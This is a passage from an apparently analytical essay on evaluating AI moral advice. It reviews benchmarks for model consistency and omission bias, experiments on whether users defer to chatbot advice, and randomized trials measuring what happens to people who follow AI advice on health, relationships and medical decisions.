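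Kilov and colleagues conclude that ready-made dilemmas exaggerate models' moral abilities. The evidence is suggestive. The drop on the new stories could be because they were messier, or because the models had seen the published ones during training. The researchers also chose the best human answer to each story, so the models were compared with better answers than a typical person would give. All six models are now old. As with the ratings of AI advice against The Ethicist, style may have influenced the judges.

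An evaluator can separate messiness from novelty by writing short and long versions of a new story with the same relevant facts. The evaluator can then test each ability by making small changes to the long version.

| Ability | Change to the story | What good advice does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant facts | Mention the dialysis once, in the middle of the quarrel | Considers how the mother will get there |
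| Ignoring irrelevant facts | Change the make of the car | Recommends the same thing |
| Asking for what is missing | Leave out whether a doctor has checked the father's eyesight | Asks, or explains how the result would matter |
| Weighing | Replace the scrapes with a near miss involving a child | Gives more weight to the danger |
| Representing disagreement | Add a sister who thinks their father should keep driving | Puts her case in terms she would accept |

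The evaluator should count irrelevant facts as well as relevant ones, because an assistant that repeated the whole story would name every relevant fact. If a story has six relevant facts and the assistant names five of them along with three irrelevant ones, it has found 83% of the relevant facts, but only 63% of the facts it named are relevant. Irrelevant details can also do harm. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a finding by Shaw and colleagues that incidental emotional details could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

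Changing a relevant fact also tests whether the assistant's stated reasons are its real ones. None of the evaluations in Snoswell and colleagues' survey tested this. If the assistant says the son should wait because his mother needs the lifts, its advice should change when a neighbour offers to drive her. The assistant also should not invent disagreement. Few people would defend hitting the father to get the keys, so presenting two sides of that question would be a mistake.

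### Benchmarks that grade moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, applies the reasoning standard on a large scale. In some of its 1,000 scenarios, a person asks for advice, and in others, an AI system must decide for itself. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these scenarios, with weights from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. An AI grader checks responses against each criterion.

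The researchers tested whether the criteria favoured particular conclusions. For 30 scenarios, they had experts write strong arguments for opposite choices. The two sides scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This supports the idea that people who disagree about what to do can still agree about what deserves consideration, though a sample of 30 could miss a modest bias.

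The models did best at avoiding harmful recommendations, meeting 81% of those criteria on average. They met 53% of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations and 48% of those for combining them logically. Part of the gap exists because a model can meet the criteria for avoiding harm by saying very little. These scores are for the models' reasoning before they answered, or summaries of it, not for the advice a user would read.

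A companion set of 150 scenarios tests reasoning within a given moral theory. Models averaged about 65% for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on overall welfare, 66% for Kant's ethics of duty, and 58% for virtue ethics, which judges acts by what a person of good character would do. An assistant may therefore represent some sides of a moral disagreement better than others, even in an answer meant to include them all.

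Zhu and Lazar reanalysed *MoReBench* and reached a more favourable conclusion than Lazar's earlier work with Kilov. They asked models to write criteria for a scenario, as the philosophers had done. Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89% of the philosophers' criteria by weight, whereas its ordinary answers scored 71%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. Some, for example, combined several demands. After AI models rewrote these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

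This is good evidence that the original scores understated what models know about moral considerations. It is weaker evidence that they advise well, because a model can list considerations without deciding which matter most. Even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, produced lists that captured 81% of the philosophers' points. The rewritten criteria were also easier to meet, and models got similar scores on them. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 89.0, compared with 90.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator choosing between assistants would need criteria that more answers fail, such as whether the recommendation follows from the reasons given.

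### Asking the same question in two ways

Consistency is easier to test than good reasoning because the evaluator doesn't need to know the right answer. If the assistant says yes to "Should I take his keys?", it should say no to "Should I leave him his keys?" Answering no to both gives the son no usable advice, but he usually won't see the contradiction because he will ask only one of the questions.

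Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test of this kind in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They tested 28 models on 687 clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. They asked about each case in six question forms. Most models chose the common-sense action in clear cases and were uncertain in ambiguous ones, but some changed their answers when the form of the question changed. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the cases and the method.

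Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. When cost-benefit reasoning conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more strongly than people. A second study, with 490 people, again found this preference for inaction (omission bias), and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", which people did not. Cheung and colleagues point out that the phrasing of a question could therefore change a model's decision even when the physical action stayed the same.

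An evaluator can distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for answering "no" only by varying both the question and what happens if the user does nothing. In a second version of the story, for example, the father might have left his keys with his son during a hospital stay and now want them back.

| Question | Favours an end to the driving | Favours letting him drive | Favours inaction | Favours "no" |
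|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father has the keys: "Should I take them?" | Yes | No | No | No |
| Father has the keys: "Should I leave them with him?" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Son has the keys: "Should I give them back?" | No | Yes | No | No |
| Son has the keys: "Should I hold on to them?" | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Each tendency produces a different column, but someone who asked only "Should I take them?" and "Should I give them back?" could not tell a preference for inaction from a preference for answering "no".

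Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, used pairs of that kind. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and a friend could end its suffering. In one version the friend waits for the driver's word, and in the other the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. The researchers built 218 pairs from Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous cases, choosing those on which a model gave conflicting answers when it played five kinds of moral philosopher. The table shows four of the eight models they tested.

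| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

GPT-4o-mini was barely more consistent than chance, since tossing a coin for each answer would favour the same outcome 50% of the time. Gemini had the least omission bias but was often biased towards action, so an evaluator should report all three columns. Telling models to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle before answering, reduced omission bias on average but increased the bias towards action. Telling them to argue against their first answer increased omission bias.

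Advising inaction both times isn't always an error, because many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and taking a man's keys may differ morally from declining to return them. A fairer test reverses the question but keeps the situation the same, because no moral theory can justify answering "no" to both "Should I take them?" and "Should I leave them with him?"

Newer models still show the problem, though its causes vary. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas, varying the question, the order of the options and their labels. On a scale where −1 means always answering "no" and +1 always answering "yes", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" itself and −0.21 from favouring the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08, but with neutral labels it tended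 strongly (+0.42) to affirm whatever the question proposed. Simply reversing the question would not have revealed this tendency. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can alter models' moral judgments.

Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words, and had two other models classify the replies. About 97.5% of the replies made a clear choice, and the two classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time. The choices largely matched the models' numerical ratings of how acceptable each course of action was. Evaluators can therefore avoid much of the problem by not forcing a one-word answer, which is closer to how assistants give advice. They should still reverse the question, because users often ask "Should I?" about one course of action, while Huang's models read a description of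 both.

### What "72% likely to be wrong" can mean

An assistant might tell the son that taking the keys is "72% likely to be wrong". This could mean that 72% of people would call it wrong, a claim that a survey can check and squared error can score. It could also mean that the act itself is probably wrong, but then a proper scoring rule has no event to compare the number with. The evaluator should have the assistant specify which meaning it intends before scoring the answer.

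In the second case, the evaluator can still check whether the number is consistent. An assistant that says 72% for "wrong" should say 28% for "not wrong". If it says 45%, the two add up to 117%, so at least one of them is mistaken. If ten rewordings of the question give answers from 55% to 85%, then "72%" is too precise, and the assistant can justify saying only "probably wrong".

Counting verdicts across rewordings gives another measure of confidence, but a simple average can mislead. Suppose assistant A always recommends taking the keys in three wordings and never does in three others, while assistant B recommends it half the time in every wording. Both recommend it 50% of the time overall. Scherrer and colleagues tell such cases apart with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 bits for a certain choice between two options to 1 bit for an even split:

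overall uncertainty = average uncertainty within each wording + disagreement between wordings

This is 0 + 1 for A and 1 + 0 for B. A gives firm advice that depends on how the son happens to ask, while B is undecided.

A model's ratings can vary even when the wording stays the same. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, had six older models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 90 short scenarios. Each model rated every scenario five times, with the scenarios in different orders. The reliability of a single rating, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.51 to 0.77 across models. Averaging five ratings raises a reliability of r to 5r/(1 + 4r), so 0.77 becomes 0.94. Someone who asks a model only once gets a less reliable answer than researchers get by averaging.

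The evaluator should also check whether confidence is lower on contested cases, because an assistant that said "72%" about everything would pass a test of stability alone. An assistant passes this check if its confidence averages 93% where nearly everyone agrees and 62% where people are evenly split. One that averages 90% and 88% seems not to adjust for the disagreement. Contradictory answers can also reveal hidden uncertainty. Huang found that wording mattered most when a model was nearly undecided, and Lee and colleagues found an average omission bias of about 30% on their contested cases, compared with 12% on the rest.

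An assistant could pass both checks and still be wrong. In a society where almost everyone accepted slavery, an assistant that steadily and confidently defended it would look stable and suitably confident. High confidence may also be justified on a contested question if people disagree mainly because one side profits from its answer. An evaluator can learn more about the advice to the son by asking what would change it. "Let him drive if new glasses fix the problem, but not if his reactions have slowed" gives the son something to find out, which a percentage does not.

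## Testing whether users weigh moral reasons or defer

Suppose the son with the car keys gets a carefully reasoned answer, reads only the recommendation and follows it. The reasoning may have earned the assistant a high score, but it had no effect on him. He has deferred, meaning that he accepted a view because of who gave it, without weighing the reasons for it. Evaluators have practical grounds for measuring deference, because users who defer are unlikely to notice a badly reasoned recommendation and will have to ask again when a similar problem comes up. Many philosophers also think that deferring is a poor way to settle a moral question, even if the answer is right.

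### The case against moral deference

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Relying on this app for moral beliefs seems wrong to many people, including Howell, though few object to relying on a map.

For Howell, whether someone has deferred depends on what sustains their belief, whatever first prompted it. The son has deferred if he believes he should take the keys only because the assistant said so, but not if its advice led him to see that his father is endangering pedestrians and he now believes it for that reason. Deferring to the assistant about facts, such as how much poor eyesight raises the risk of a crash, seems harmless. Howell is somewhat troubled by people who have an advisor weigh values they already hold, such as safety and independence, and most troubled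 by people who adopt a new basic value on someone else's word.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, objects that deferring doesn't produce understanding. Someone who understands why an act is right can explain it in their own words, use that reason to work out what to do in a similar case, and correctly explain that case too. These abilities take practice, and a verdict without reasons seldom provides them. Hills also thinks that deferring makes right actions less admirable. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third who means well but gives correct change only because someone said it was right. In Hills's view, the third shopkeeper's act is right but lacks moral worth, because the shopkeeper didn't choose it for the reasons that make it right.

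Howell's own objection, as Hills summarises it, is that a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together, but someone who learns by deferring that they should help the needy may feel no urge to do it. Hills replies that the feelings may come later, so deferring could be a first step. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) mentions a further objection, that borrowed moral views are inauthentic.

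### When deferring may be right

*Moral Deference* defends deferring by arguing that, other things being equal, we have a duty to minimise our risk of acting wrongly. Suppose that, on moral questions with two options, the son is right 70% of the time and his advisor is right 85% of the time. Always deferring cuts his risk of acting wrongly from 30% to 15%. If he instead weighs the advisor's reasons, and so follows 90% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones, he will be right 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 84% of the time. That is slightly less often than if he always deferred, so the case for weighing reasons can't always rest on accuracy.

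Some people also have good reason to distrust their own judgment. Hills recounts Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist, even when he can't see why. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* argues that relying on others for moral beliefs is no more problematic than relying on them for other beliefs. According to Hills, Sliwa thinks many examples seem odd for other reasons, such as the person being ignorant of something basic or wanting to avoid responsibility.

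The critics accept much of this. Howell agrees that people who need to defer should often do so, and thinks the fault lies in the person rather than the act. Hills agrees that some people would do better to follow someone else's judgment than their own. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) argues, rightly I think, that the value of understanding is a reason not to settle for someone's word, but not a reason to ignore it.

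The defence of deference applies to an AI assistant only if the assistant is more reliable than the user. Users seldom get feedback on moral questions that would show them whether it is. An early version of ChatGPT influenced people's moral judgments even though it contradicted itself.

### Following ChatGPT with and without its reasons

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release, and it argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 US residents, who then judged a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will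 kill one person. In the "bridge" version, they can stop it only by pushing a stranger into its path. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor.

The advice influenced judgments in both versions, whether it was labeled as coming from ChatGPT or from a "moral advisor". In the bridge version, 63% approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT had argued for it, and 25% when it had argued against it. With the "moral advisor" label, the figures were 72% and 17%. The analysis included only the 767 people who correctly identified both the advisor and the advice. People who had forgotten the advice were probably less influenced by it, so these figures may overstate its effect on the average reader.

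About 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Yet the judgments they thought they would have made still differed depending on which advice they had read. An evaluator therefore can't rely on asking users whether they deferred.

For *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, the same researchers took two of ChatGPT's answers about the sacrifice and made a version of each without the arguments. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan in advance. 1,269 people passed the same checks. The table shows the share who approved of pushing the stranger.

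| Advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Moral advisor", with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| "Moral advisor", no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Across both labels, the average gap was 50 points with arguments and 56.5 without. The margin of error on the difference is roughly 9 points, so the arguments are unlikely to have increased the advice's influence by more than about 3 points. This is good evidence that these particular arguments had little effect.

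People did notice the arguments, rating ChatGPT's advice 3.95 for plausibility with an argument and 3.29 without one, on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who followed the advice rated the same advice, with the same argument, as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT (4.31) than from the moral advisor (3.79), although they thought ChatGPT had less moral authority. The researchers suspect that people followed the advice first and justified it to themselves afterwards.

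### Labels, past performance and absurd reasons

Landes, Francis and Everett used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others, rather than dilemmas few people will ever face, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for 200 dollars and then finds they could get 300 dollars online. Participants in the UK marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one.

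In Study 1, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but half the participants were told that it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. People who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read unselfish advice, depending on the label. They rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, and as more trustworthy when the advice was unselfish. Consistent with this, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) found that participants were averse to moral advice from AI across four preregistered studies with 2,604 people. In Study 1, however, the advice labelled as AI was not detectably less influential, despite the AI's lower ratings.

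Study 2 varied the advisor's past performance. 490 people judged a dilemma and then asked "AdviceAI" two questions of their own. AdviceAI was GPT-4o, instructed to give either very useful or useless advice. The useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work. Everyone then received sensible advice, selfish or unselfish, about the original dilemma and judged it again. Having given useless answers earlier did not reduce the advisor's influence. Jones and colleagues had also found that a bad record made no difference without feedback, but their participants might not have known that the advisor was wrong, whereas people in Study 2 had seen for themselves that the advice was useless.

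In Study 3, AdviceAI gave all 663 participants useful answers to their own questions and then recommended the selfish option. It gave either ordinary reasons, no reasons (only a neutral summary of the dilemma) or absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. The table shows how each change affected ratings and influence. The margins and the figure for good reasons are approximate and were calculated from the published statistics.

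| Comparison | Ratings of the advisor or advice | Difference in influence (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: philosopher or AI label | Reliability 57.6 and 51.1 out of 100 | 2 points (±11) |
| Study 2: useful or useless earlier advice | Quality 38.0 and −33.4, on a scale from −50 to 50 | 5 points more after useless advice (±10) |
| Study 3: good reasons or none | Higher with good reasons | 3 points more with good reasons (±4) |
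| Study 3: absurd reasons or none | Lower with absurd reasons | 14 points less with absurd reasons (±4) |

Quality ratings in Study 2 differed by 3.44 standard deviations, a very large gap, so it is striking that the study did not find less influence after useless advice. Study 1 is weaker evidence because its margin is almost as large as the effect of the advice itself. But the trolley experiments also found similar influence for both labels, as did four studies in Wolff's *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026).

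Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether each piece of advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. The absurd reasons clearly made the advice less persuasive, which supports the first part of this conclusion. They may even have turned people against the recommendation, because people moved 7 points away from it after reading them. But the researchers had not predicted this shift, and no group judged the dilemma twice without advice, so some of the shift could come from being asked again.

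The evidence for the second part, that people then defer, is weaker. A recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points, and one with good reasons moved them about 10. The difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error is wide enough that a recommendation with good reasons could have been twice as persuasive as one without any.

### Whether advice offers an easy way out

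Krügel and colleagues have a different explanation for why people follow unreasoned advice. A moral dilemma forces a distressing choice between two bad options, and they suggest that people welcome any advice because it offers an easy escape. *Justification optional*, the published version of the 1,269-person experiment, says more cautiously that advice might offer an easy way out. The reported results include no measure of distress or relief, so support for this explanation has to come from elsewhere.

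If the explanation is right, people should follow advice more when they find a decision hard. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 130 people judged both trolley dilemmas and then read ChatGPT's arguments against their answers. About 32% reversed their judgment in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version. In both, people who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it, while trust in AI made no detectable difference. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people, in which those with a greater fear of being wrong were more influenced by both expert and AI advice. Again, this was unrelated to trust in AI.

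These results fit the explanation but don't rule out others. People who are unsure have good reason to give advice more weight, whether or not it relieves them.

Other results count against the idea that people welcome any advice. In Wolff's first study, which used nine life-and-death dilemmas, advice to respect a moral rule influenced people, but advice to sacrifice someone for the greater good had little effect. In Study 3 by Landes and colleagues, advice had much less influence when the reasons given for it were absurd. Their laptop dilemma can't have distressed many people, yet advice still changed people's answers. Relief may partly explain why people follow advice in trolley problems, but it seems a poor explanation for everyday cases.

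An experimenter could test more directly whether people use advice mainly to avoid choosing for themselves. One group could be told that a coin toss had chosen their recommendation. If people mainly want to avoid the choice, the coin should influence them nearly as much as an advisor does, and more in difficult dilemmas than in easy ones. Another group could be allowed to skip the question, in which case advice should influence them less than it influences people who must answer.

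### What equal uptake does not prove

Even if people follow a recommendation equally often with and without reasons, they may not be deferring, because they can supply the reasons themselves. People who read the trolley problem already know that pushing one person would save five. In Study 3, the advice without reasons was to sell the laptop "for more money", and it repeated both prices. Someone who read this might think again about what they could do with another 100 dollars, and so weigh a reason the assistant hadn't argued for.

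The reasons may also have been too weak to add anything. Krügel and colleagues describe ChatGPT's arguments as not particularly deep. In Study 1, people rated the quality of the selfish advice at only 39 out of 100, and Study 3 used advice from that set as its example of good reasons. Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. If an argument persuades ten people in a hundred and puts off ten others, uptake stays the same even though twenty people responded to it.

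If users follow advice more often when it includes reasons, that also doesn't prove they understood the reasons. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. People may treat the presence of reasons as a sign of quality without considering the reasons themselves.

### Adding a transfer question

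An evaluator can learn more by asking users to apply the reason to a new case. Suppose the assistant advises the son to seek his father's agreement before taking the keys. The evaluator randomly assigns people to read one of these versions, all of about the same length, or no advice:

| Version | What follows the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Good reason | "He still understands the problem, so he may agree to stop driving." |
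| No reason | A neutral summary of the situation |
| Bad reason | "He has owned the car for nine years." |

The bad reason should be irrelevant but not absurd, so that it tests whether people consider the reason itself. People can reject an absurd reason just by noticing that something has gone wrong with the assistant. The good reason should be one that few people think of unprompted. The evaluator can check this by asking a separate group to list the relevant considerations before they see any advice.

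A week later, everyone judges whether a woman should seek her mother's agreement before taking over her bank account. For half of them, the mother forgets bills but can discuss her finances. For the other half, she has advanced dementia and no longer understands what a bank account is, so the reason for seeking agreement no longer applies. The results might look like this (the numbers are made up):

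| Earlier advice | Would seek the father's agreement | Would seek the mother's, if she understands | Would seek the mother's, if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| Without a reason | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| With the good reason | 70% | 80% | 30% |

Uptake was the same with and without the reason. But people who had read only the recommendation became more willing to seek agreement in both new cases, as if they had learned a rule. The gap between the two cases stayed at 20 points, as it was without advice. Among people who had read the reason, the gap grew to 50 points, so they had learned when the recommendation applies. A test that used only the first new case would have made the two groups look much more alike.

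The transfer question tests one of the abilities on Hills's list, and asking people to explain their answers would test others. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that the list is too narrow, partly because it leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has cared for a parent with dementia may understand the woman's situation in a way that wouldn't show up in answers to either question. The evaluator should also have people with different moral views check that the reason separates the two cases. Some may think the daughter should seek her mother's agreement out of respect, even if her mother can't understand.

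Howell's definition depends on what sustains a belief, which suggests another test. After people have judged the father's case, the evaluator can tell them that the recommendation was chosen at random and ask again. Those who return to their original view were probably relying on the assistant. Those who keep the new view may have understood the reason, or they may have come to think of the view as their own, as many participants in the first trolley experiment apparently did. The transfer question can help distinguish these two explanations.

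## Measuring what happens to people who use the advice

The son with the car keys may understand why he should seek his father's agreement, yet still make his father furious and end up without the keys. To find out whether advice helps, an evaluator has to follow the people who use it and compare them with similar people who don't. The comparison is needed because people often ask for advice when things are going badly, and many of their problems would have eased anyway.

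*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot meant to change how people think about a breakup. A month later, users' scores on a distress scale had fallen by an average of 9.84 points, compared with 7.26 points in the control group. Without the control group, readers might have attributed the whole improvement to the chatbot, rather than the 2.58-point difference, which is about a quarter of it. That estimate is tentative because the one-month analysis was exploratory and only 173 people responded.

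### Choosing the comparison group

Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, apart from chance differences. The evaluator then has to decide what the comparison group should do instead, and this choice determines which effect the study measures.

| Comparison group | Question it answers | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | Is the advice better than nothing? | Stopping to think about the problem may help by itself |
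| Usual sources | Is the assistant better than what people would otherwise use? | Some people may use another AI assistant |
| Advice from a person | Does it matter who gives the advice? | The result depends on how skilled and careful the person is |
| Conversation without advice | Does advice add anything to talking? | The conversation may cheer people up or contain some advice |
| Another version of the assistant | Does a change in design help? | Both versions may be useless, or harmful |

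*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a trial offered to 5,960 users of the Google Health App, compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an AI agent that prepares people to see a doctor. People who used the agents were more likely to say they felt prepared than people who used the chatbot. Every participant used an AI, so the trial can't show whether either kind is better than preparing alone. Participants answered the survey right after the conversation, so their answers can't show how the visit went.

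People who get advice and people who don't should otherwise do the same things in an experiment. In Maier and colleagues' lottery experiment, people with an advisor stated a preferred donation before the conversation and made a final choice after it, while people without an advisor chose only once. Any difference between the two groups could come partly from considering the question twice.

### A trial of personal advice

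*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials of everyday advice, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The 2,302 participants, a broadly representative sample of UK adults, chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. Most then discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

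The researchers varied three features of the model's instructions: whether they emphasised safety, whether they asked for specific actions or general advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details. The combinations produced eight advice groups, and a ninth group talked to the model about hobbies or interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they felt.

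In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the model also made suggestions about hobbies. Giving the model personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two features made no detectable difference.

People followed serious advice nearly as readily as trivial advice. An AI grader rated how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each recommendation was, and more than 60% of people reported following recommendations with high or very high stakes. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't adjust their reliance to the consequences of being wrong. They may be right, but they did not assign the stakes at random or establish which recommendations were correct. For example, someone who follows advice to leave a bad job may be relying on it appropriately.

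The advice did not improve well-being more than chatting about hobbies did. The researchers combined several questionnaires on mood, sleep, health and social life into one score and compared how much each person's score had changed from the start.

| Time of measurement | Advice groups minus hobby group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

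Talking about hobbies gave the other group a temporary lift, so the early difference doesn't necessarily mean that the advice upset people. By the follow-up, well-being was roughly back to its starting level in both groups. The researchers also checked separately for harm to a few people, which averages can hide. About 6 to 8% of people in each group had moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety, or had clearly worse symptoms, and the researchers found no difference between groups.

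Because everyone in the trial talked to an AI, it can't show whether advice is better than no conversation. It also tested only one session, with a model that is now old, and relied on people's own reports of what they had done. Some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers expected it.

The trial also had a safety filter that ordinary users of GPT-4o did not have. A second model checked each reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply, according to the researchers' later review. The low rate of harm is encouraging, but it depends on the filter. The professionals whose ratings trained the filter often disagreed with each other (Cohen's kappa was between 0.11 and 0.35), though the researchers discarded the least reliable ratings.

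### Why people who follow advice may do better anyway

Participants in the advice groups who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, by 0.11 on the well-being score at follow-up. In the hobby group, the difference between people who followed suggestions and those who didn't was 0.17. Either almost any suggestion helps, or people who follow suggestions differ from people who don't, so the result in the advice groups doesn't establish that the content of the advice made the difference.

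Useless advice could produce this pattern. Suppose 60 of 100 people are keen to change and will improve by 5 points, while the other 40 will improve by 1, whatever advice they get. If 54 of the keen people and 20 of the others follow the advice, the followers will improve by 3.9 points on average and everyone else by 1.9, a 2-point difference that the advice did not cause.

Evaluators can't make people follow advice, but they can randomly choose who is offered it and compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly gave a link to a medical chatbot to half of the patients booking appointments with certain doctors at a large public hospital in China. The main comparison covered 11,666 visits and used outcomes from the hospital's records.

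Patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had access. Even so, access reduced the chance of a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the chance of a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. These changes matched the chatbot's advice, which usually included warnings when it mentioned medicines but recommended tests without any caution 94.5% of the time.

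To estimate the effect on the patients who used it, Chen and colleagues divide the effect of the offer by the extra share of patients who used the chatbot because of it:

effect of use = effect of offer / share who used it = −4.6 / 0.171 = −27 percentage points

This assumes that the offer changed nothing for patients who ignored it. The result applies only to the kind of patient who accepts such an offer, and these patients were more often young, male and employed. Simply comparing users with non-users would have mixed the chatbot's effect with the effects of those differences.

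The control patients saw the same doctors as the patients who used the chatbot, and those doctors might have changed their habits after meeting patients with AI advice. That would have made the chatbot's effect look smaller. Chen and colleagues therefore also randomly chose 62 doctors whose patients never got access. Patients without the chatbot received similar care from both groups of doctors, so there was no sign that the doctors' habits had changed.

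Hospital records are stronger evidence than self-reports, but they don't show whether the advice was good. Fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, since Chinese hospitals often overprescribe, or some patients may have missed medicine they needed. Patients with access were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but the difference was only marginally significant and could reflect a change in when people seek care. They also said they were less satisfied and less likely to follow the doctor's advice, though only 13% of patients answered that survey.

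### When a good model doesn't help its users

A trial can also measure whether people make better decisions in cases with known answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

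The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. They also tested the models alone and with another AI model simulating the patient.

| | Relevant condition | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models with simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |
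| People using the models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |

People using the models chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out important details, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. When a model did mention the right condition, people often left it out of their final answer. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were right, and people did little to separate the right ones from the wrong ones, since 39% of the conditions they listed were right.

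Testing with simulated patients instead of people would have misled an evaluator. The simulated patients did better than real users, and their scores in each scenario hardly predicted how real users would do. Their scores for naming conditions had no relationship to real users' scores. Scores on medical exam questions also predicted real users' performance poorly.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, so the low scores may not apply to current models, which might ask better questions. Participants were also imagining the symptoms. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to do so. Testing with real users is still worthwhile for better models, because they can also fail to get the right information from users.

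### When advice helps some people and harms others

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) measured business results after randomly giving some small-business owners in Kenya access to an assistant based on GPT-4. The draft describes a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs. Harvard Business School's AI Institute, describing the published version, says only that the team followed over 300.

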